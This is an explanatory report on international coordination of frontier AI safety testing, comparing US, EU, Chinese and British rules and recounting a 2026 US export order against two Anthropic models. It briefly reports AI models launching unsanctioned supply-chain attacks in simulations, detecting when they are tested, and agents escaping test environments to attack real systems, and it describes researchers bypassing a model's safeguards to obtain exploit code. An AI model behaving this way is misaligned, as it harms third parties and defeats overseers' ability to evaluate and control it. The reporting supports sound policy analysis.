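# International coordination of frontier AI safety testing and its effect on competition between states

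## What is frontier AI safety testing, and what would sharing its rules mean?

Frontier AI safety testing means putting the most capable AI models through structured trials, ideally before release. Testers want to know what harm a model could do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when it acts on its own. The companies that build the models run these trials themselves. Since the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain, several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models.

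Each government still mostly decides for itself what a test must show and who may use a model afterwards. Some governments and companies propose that states agree on common tests, meaning tests whose methods and pass marks several states have accepted, and that models which pass should be widely available. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed a forum for this purpose. Whether such an arrangement could widen access without giving any state an advantage over the others depends a good deal on how testing works.

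### What counts as a frontier model

General-purpose AI models handle many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Developers train a model on very large amounts of data, which adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. Anyone who has the file of these strengths, called weights or parameters, and enough computing power can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that, and most states have no such company.

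A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of standard tests is no more than twelve months behind the best. Regulators tend to prefer a proxy, the computing power used in training, because it is easier to administer and companies can predict whether a model will qualify. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages of training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A threshold that counts only the first stage of training misses both, so the proxy has become less reliable.

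The one-year boundary matters for any international rule because it includes the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, depending on the ability. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. A testing agreement without China would therefore leave out a good part of the frontier.

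### What a test measures

To test a model for dangerous capabilities, evaluators give it tasks that an attacker would have to complete and record how far it gets. British and American government testers did this in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, they gave the model a foothold in a simulated, deliberately vulnerable corporate network and left it to attempt a 32-step attack path across four subnets. It completed the path in one of ten attempts.

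Safeguard tests assume that the model has a dangerous ability. Evaluators try to get past the protections that should keep users from it, such as trained refusals or filters on questions and answers. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique that defeats even the best-defended systems. In October it examined a different protection, the removal of hazardous material from training data, in open-weight models that work with proteins. Removing the material was effective, but a user might be able to undo the effect by training the model further.

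Tests of conduct examine what a model does without being asked. In simulations that UK AISI reported in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

Saying that a model has passed a safety test means almost nothing on its own. A very capable model with strong safeguards and consistent behavior may be fit for release as a monitored service but not as open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. States that want a common pass mark have to agree on whether it covers capability, safeguards, behavior or some combination, and for which kind of release.

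They also have to agree on how to run the test, because this affects the result. UK AISI found that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent may use changes its measured capability, so two institutes that set different limits could reach different verdicts on the same model and tasks. Some models also detect that they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so many signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not regard its own results as reliable evidence of how the model really behaves. Finally, a test can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour that evaluators find is a lower bound on the worst a model can do.

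### Who tests, and what they need to see

Developers know their models best, but they gain from an early release, and their safety teams can come under pressure to sign off in time for a launch. Outside evaluators such as Apollo Research and the non-profit METR have less of that conflict, but they depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model. Unlike either group, AI safety institutes can draw on what their governments know about threats to national security, a benefit that UK AISI cited in 2024. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people on frontier safety evaluation.

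What a tester can find depends on the access the developer gives. The table lists the four kinds of access that Brundage and colleagues distinguish, with the benefits and risks that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it helps to find | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
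| Black-box | Queries and answers | Obvious dangers and ways round safeguards | Little about the model's design |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | More exact estimates of ability; weaknesses that queries miss | The model's size and architecture |
| White-box | The parameters and everything that happens inside the model as it runs | Hidden abilities and behaviour | In the worst case, the parameters themselves |
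| Outside-the-box | Training data and records, source code, versions of the model without refusals | Gaps in the developer's own testing | Methods that a competitor could copy |

Most outside testers get black-box access and little time. A European code of practice treats twenty working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Longer testing takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. Developers can give deeper access without handing over the model, since testers can work through an interface while the parameters stay on the company's servers, or visit the company's premises.

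Researchers define the levels of access to a model differently. Charnock and colleagues count seeing a model's written-out reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Two governments that promised each other black-box testing could therefore find that they had promised different things. Such a misunderstanding matters more when the tester works for a foreign state, because a leak then does more harm than the loss of a trade secret.

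### Four degrees of sharing

The least demanding way for states to share testing is to exchange methods, because they can follow the same guidance without accepting one another's results. Ten institutes exchange methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). UK AISI (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers tests that score a model's answers by repeatable methods, without direct human judgement. The Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) describes the guidance as an aid to third-party evaluators and to organisations that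 assess models for governments and businesses.

Running tests jointly goes further, because two governments then look at the same evidence. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 jointly and published one set of findings, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Each government could still decide for itself what to do.

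Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another state's test result instead of repeating the test. A developer could then test once and release in many countries, which appeals to companies. OpenAI, in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, calls for national institutions that share methods and recognise trusted evidence. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) gives promoting mutual recognition as one of the reasons institutes formed the Network. States already have international arrangements for accepting one another's certificates, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, checks whether a country's accreditation body has joined them. But AI testing lacks an agreed standard for passing. Brundage and colleagues observe that the criteria for passing or failing an evaluation often remain implicit, and a government can hardly recognise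 a result without knowing the standard behind it.

The furthest step would be a single international body that tests for all states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the network of national institutes as a stage on the way to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear facilities. States would have to trust the agency's testers instead of each other's, and give those testers access to some of the world's most valuable commercial secrets. States are far from creating such an agency. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that only a few countries take part even in joint assessments of frontier risks.

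### How a model reaches the public

Passing a safety test does not determine who gets access to a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that existing capability thresholds specify what developers must do as models grow stronger but contain little about who may obtain the resulting abilities.

Most people use a frontier model through a company's service, either an app or a connection that lets other software query it. The company keeps the model's weights (its learned parameters) and can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. For models with dangerous abilities, companies sometimes restrict access to approved users. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems. A company can also publish the weights, as Moonshot did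 with Kimi K3 under a custom licence. Outsiders can then run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it.

Broad access means that the general public in most countries can use a model, whether through a service or as open weights. Conditional access means that only states or companies that follow agreed rules can have it. Economists distinguish between club goods and public goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes a club good as one that many can use at once but from which a provider can exclude people, such as a satellite network. A model offered as a service fits that description even when the whole world is using it. Open weights come much closer to a public good, from which nobody can exclude anyone. A promise of broad access is therefore more dependable when it is kept through open weights, because a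 provider can later restrict a service.

### The claim and its three parts

The hope behind common tests depends on three claims: that states can agree on the tests, that passing them will lead to broad access, and that no state will gain an advantage. Any one of these could be false even if the other two were true. States might agree on every test, but a company could still reserve a passing model for its best customers, or a government could forbid its export. Broad access can also happen without any agreement, as it does whenever a developer publishes the weights of a strong model. Even if common tests led to broad access, the developer's home government might have had the model for months before anyone else.

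"No advantage" also has two meanings. It can mean that a rule is neutral, leaving the relative positions of states unchanged, or that it is equalising, narrowing the gap between them. Requiring every frontier model to spend the same twenty working days with testers would be neutral, because leaders and followers would all release later and the gap would stay roughly the same. Requiring developers to publish the weights of every model that passed would be equalising, because states that could never have built the model would have a copy.

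A government in the lead can accept a neutral rule but has reason to resist an equalising one. A government that is behind may see a neutral rule as little more than a way to keep it behind. Both could sign a treaty under which no state gains an advantage, and each could later accuse the other of breaking it because they interpret "advantage" differently.

Some kinds of sharing are probably close to neutral. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares such sharing to that between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety information and standards. The comparison is weaker where safety work also makes models more capable, an overlap that Blomquist and colleagues count among the main obstacles to cooperation.

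### What a state could gain

The simplest advantage is time, because a government that sees a model before its release can prepare its defences or use the model while others wait. The state that tests most deeply also gains information, since close access to a foreign model can reveal how its developer built it. Developers that avoid testing save money, and Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers submit to audits, the responsible ones will bear a cost that the others escape. A state that controls the standard can shape tests to suit its own companies, and CAISI (2026) has announced that in the Network's discussions it will "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. Some states can also control access by ordering a company to stop serving foreigners, as the United States did in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's models.

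## What testing and export rules does a frontier model face in different states?

A company that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, the European Union, China and Britain faces four different testing regimes. China requires companies to pass a government assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, though the assessment mainly concerns the content of the chatbot's answers. The European Union requires developers to test their own models and can punish them afterwards. The American federal government and the British government test models by agreement with developers, although American companies have found their government's requests hard to refuse. Export rules also limit which chips a developer can buy and, in some cases, which foreigners can use the finished model.

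### The United States: a voluntary review with a secret threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. It also required them to set the capability level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Only cyber capabilities count, so the order would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

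The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for covered models. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early. In the text, the 30 days run before release to other trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer. Commentators, including De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, often describe the 30 days simply as running before release.

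The order sets no pass mark and no penalty, and section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials can still act under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreign access to two models that Anthropic had already released.

Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company's explanation that the government had requested this, and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The think tank, which is sharply critical of the administration, concludes that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models. One directive and one delayed launch are limited evidence for that,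 but OpenAI did act as though it needed a licence when it held back the broad launch for twelve days until the government cleared it.

Outsiders cannot settle the argument, because the framework is secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In November the administration declined to produce key documents for the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

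Secrecy on this scale is unusual even for security rules. De Mooy points out that export controls have for decades used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A public threshold for computing power or ability could likewise tell AI developers whether to expect a review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know whether the framework stops developers from sharing a covered model with other governments. This is the most awkward gap for any international scheme.

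CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, runs a separate programme. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the model's underlying capabilities. The agreements cover national-security risks in general and are broader than the executive order's cyber benchmark.

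The centre is small, however. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the four layers of control the companies promised. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyber and biological threats, and has an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator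 checks it again, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports.

The commitment creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes, and most of it has yet to start. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due a month later. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the document as a path towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One weakness in the wording is that the auditor checks whether controls operate "as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so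 two companies could both satisfy their auditors with very different levels of caution.

Congress may replace some of these rules. Bills introduced by August include the AI Kill Switch Act and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The latter would require independent audits and security testing.

### California and the problem of the threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), imposes binding duties on companies. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (basic arithmetic steps), including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

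Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for measuring and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

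The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new frontier model, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

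California sets no pass mark either. A developer breaks the law by failing to report, misleading the public or departing from its own framework, but not simply by releasing a model that the state considers too dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this design by arguing that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that governments need more evidence about the risks to inform later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, a small-scale form of mutual recognition that could interest diplomats.

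The threshold already misses much of the frontier. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, even though this might cover more of its own models than of its competitors'.

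The European Union already uses the lower figure (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under Europe's rules for the riskiest models but needs no release report in California.

AI companies have begun to discuss other measures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss misses what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, as does a threshold that counts only the first stage of training.

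### The European Union: duties first, inspection afterwards

Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

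Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model against theft and attack. Most developers can show compliance by following the code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. Signatories report on each model's risks to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises compliance, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators. Much as developers do in California, they decide for themselves, by criteria set beforehand, whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

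The Commission has much stronger powers than California, and it has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a developer. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

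Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models to report serious incidents. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* shows that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning models set up for some use, and not for the models themselves. A developer whose model caused harm before anyone had built it into a product could therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

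Lawyers also dispute how far the Act applies to laboratory work. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that this covers the cases in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, as The Next Web reported in October 2026.

However, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which would extend the duty to manage risk back into development. The EU AI Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent that escapes its test environment and attacks a real company's servers. California avoids the problem by expressly covering risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

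### China: numerical pass marks, mostly for content

China regulates generative AI services more than the models behind them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials review the filing before launch and can test the service with their own questions, so filing works much like approval.

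China's cybersecurity standards committee set the thresholds for the assessment in a technical document issued in February 2024, and a 2025 national standard builds on it. The document lists 31 risks, from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider must test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a control set it should answer.

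No other government in this comparison has published pass marks as exact as these. A foreign government can learn very little from them about whether the model can find software vulnerabilities or help to make a weapon. The non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, discusses those dangers. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, already covered loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

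A provider that breaks the Interim Measures may have to correct or suspend its service, and the authorities can block a foreign service that does not comply. They have had little need to block the leading American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in mainland China.

### Britain: testing by agreement

Britain has no statute on frontier models. UK AISI tests them before release when developers agree, but it cannot demand access to a model or stop a launch. It can publish its findings and advise developers to fix weaknesses. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves, but no British regulator enforces the promise.

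Britain achieves more with this arrangement than its legal position would suggest, partly because UK AISI has about eight times the American centre's budget. The institute depends on developers' goodwill for access, except to open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which it can test without permission.

### Export rules

US export controls mainly cover the chips used to train and run models. The Commerce Department has required licences for sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Its main measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. The controls apply to data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H200 performs roughly 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

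In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy for part of this range and began to consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on volume. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not because it scores about 36,000.

These export controls are meant to maintain a gap between states, but they have exemptions. Chips for consumer use face lighter rules, and under the law in early 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent controlled chips in a data centre abroad because no hardware crossed into China.

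No comparable standing rule covers the models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration dropped it four months later. The government has instead used a single order, the June directive against Anthropic, and Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* considers export law poorly suited to that purpose. American export rules do not cover published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, because the developer no longer controls the model.

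On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

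Washington's June directive cut off foreigners' access to a service but did not restrict published weights. Beijing's draft would instead require a licence to transfer the model, while leaving the service open.

### Two models in four jurisdictions

Suppose an American company has a closed model that was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and is very good at hacking. In the United States, the company gives the model to CAISI under its testing agreement and asks the NSA whether the model is covered. If it is, the government may have the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and the public gets it after them. No law requires the company to wait, but after June it probably will. California requires no release report because the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

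In the European Union, the company must notify the Commission, test the model and document its risks, but it can launch without approval. In Britain, it can choose whether to let UK AISI test the model. In China, it would have to pass the content assessment and file the model with regulators, so it most likely won't launch there.

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, trained with the same amount of computing power. The company needs a filing for its own chatbot in China, but the Interim Measures do not treat publishing weights for other developers as a service to the public. The draft export controls might require a simplified licence if the model contains a listed technology that is not yet public.

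In the European Union the company has the same duties as its American competitor, because the Act's exemptions for open-source developers do not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission could fine the company and order a recall, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. American and British testers can download and examine the model without the company's permission, but only once it is available to everyone.

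Even the European duties would not apply to a somewhat smaller model. Engineers commonly estimate that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Its successors are larger, which increases the computation needed, but more efficient training reduces it.

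| Rule | What is tested | By whom | When | Published criteria | What failure leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capabilities | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None; the threshold is classified | Nothing stated |
| US: CAISI agreements | National-security capabilities and risks | CAISI and other agencies | Before and after release | No pass mark | Voluntary improvements |
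| US: Joint Commitment | Whether the company's controls work | Internal team and outside auditor | During training and use | Four layers of control; no pass mark | The company fixes the problem |
| California: SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Developer, with outside evaluators if it chooses | Before or at release | The developer's own framework | Up to $1 million for breaking the framework or failing to report |
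| EU: AI Act | Systemic risk | Developer and outside evaluators; the Commission if it decides to | Throughout the model's life | Duties in the Act and the code; the developer sets the acceptable level | Orders to restrict or withdraw the model; fines up to 3 per cent of turnover |
| China: Interim Measures | Mainly the content of answers | Provider, then the Cyberspace Administration | Before public launch | Numerical pass marks | No filing, or an order to correct or suspend the service |
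| Britain | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and conduct | UK AISI | Before release if the developer agrees | No pass mark | Advice to the developer |

### Where the rules repeat each other and where they collide

Two rules overlap if a developer can satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. They conflict if obeying one means breaking the other, or if one government cannot use the other's test results.

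Much of what the American, European and British rules require overlaps. A developer can use the same assessment of whether its model could help with a biological attack in California's release report, the file for the AI Office and the outside auditor's papers under the Joint Commitment. CAISI and UK AISI may then each test for the same ability. The different computing thresholds are a nuisance, but a developer that prepares for 10^25 has also prepared for 10^26. Governments could remove much of this work by agreeing on a common format for the evidence, without giving up any power to decide. How the savings would be divided between large and small companies is a separate question.

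A company that runs a model as a service can filter answers only for Chinese users, so it can comply with China's content rules and other countries' rules at the same time. Open weights are the same in every country, so whatever the developer trained into them for the Chinese market also reaches users abroad unless someone trains it out. Chinese and European rules also require tests for different things, so a Chinese filing cannot replace a European risk assessment, or vice versa.

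A developer could face conflicting legal requirements over who may access its model. The Commission can require it to give European evaluators access, and can fine it for refusing. An order like the June directive would bar those evaluators from the same model because they are foreign nationals. A Chinese developer could face a similar conflict if the Commission requested source code containing a technology on Beijing's final list.

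The classified American threshold causes a less visible conflict, because a foreign government that has never seen the benchmark cannot accept the NSA's decision in place of its own test.

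## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to two models?

In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most capable models. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. American and British government testers had probed the models' safeguards before release, so the episode shows that safety testing does not guarantee continued access if a government later becomes alarmed.

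### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 went to the general public, and only its heavy safeguards kept people from using similar abilities. These safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

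Testers, including the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff, had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned at the launch that it probably could not rule out narrower jailbreaks.

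Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around one safeguard. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Rasser reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the Treasury secretary, and that the government's order followed within about 24 hours.

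The two sides disagree about what happened in those hours. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, which is that officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Both could be true if Anthropic heard the evidence and did not think it justified a recall.

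The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (published by Bloomberg and reprinted in News Times, 2026). That covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and within hours it disabled both models for all customers but left its older models running.

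Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the better protected of the two models, remained unavailable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and that Lutnick confirmed this publicly. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated with the government over its foreign partners.

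### A new use of export law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They suit an emergency because few people have to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the department had sent this one without an interagency review. He said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

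Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

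Lawyers mainly doubted that using a hosted model is an export. The model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user sends text and gets text back. The department itself had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

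The department's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can use distillation, training its own model on another model's answers, to extract some of that model's abilities without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies a precedent that complicates this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the department does not count showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

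Rozenshtein gives the government more credit. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer containing attack code might qualify. But this would justify controlling only those answers. To ban every foreign use of the model, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block such answers, which was the technical point in dispute.

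The scope was also new, because the military-intelligence rule covers a short list of countries and Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later. In late July, Rasser still called the legal question unsettled. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409.

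### Allies on the wrong side of the line

IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, strongly objects that the directive covered a French or British engineer defending a power grid but not a cybercriminal with an American passport. The ban also covered some of the people best placed to fix the problem. Foreign researchers at Anthropic lost access to their own company's models for two weeks, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the restrictions extended to AI safety institutes outside the United States. Britain got no exemption, even though UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. When Downing Street asked for one, the White House replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

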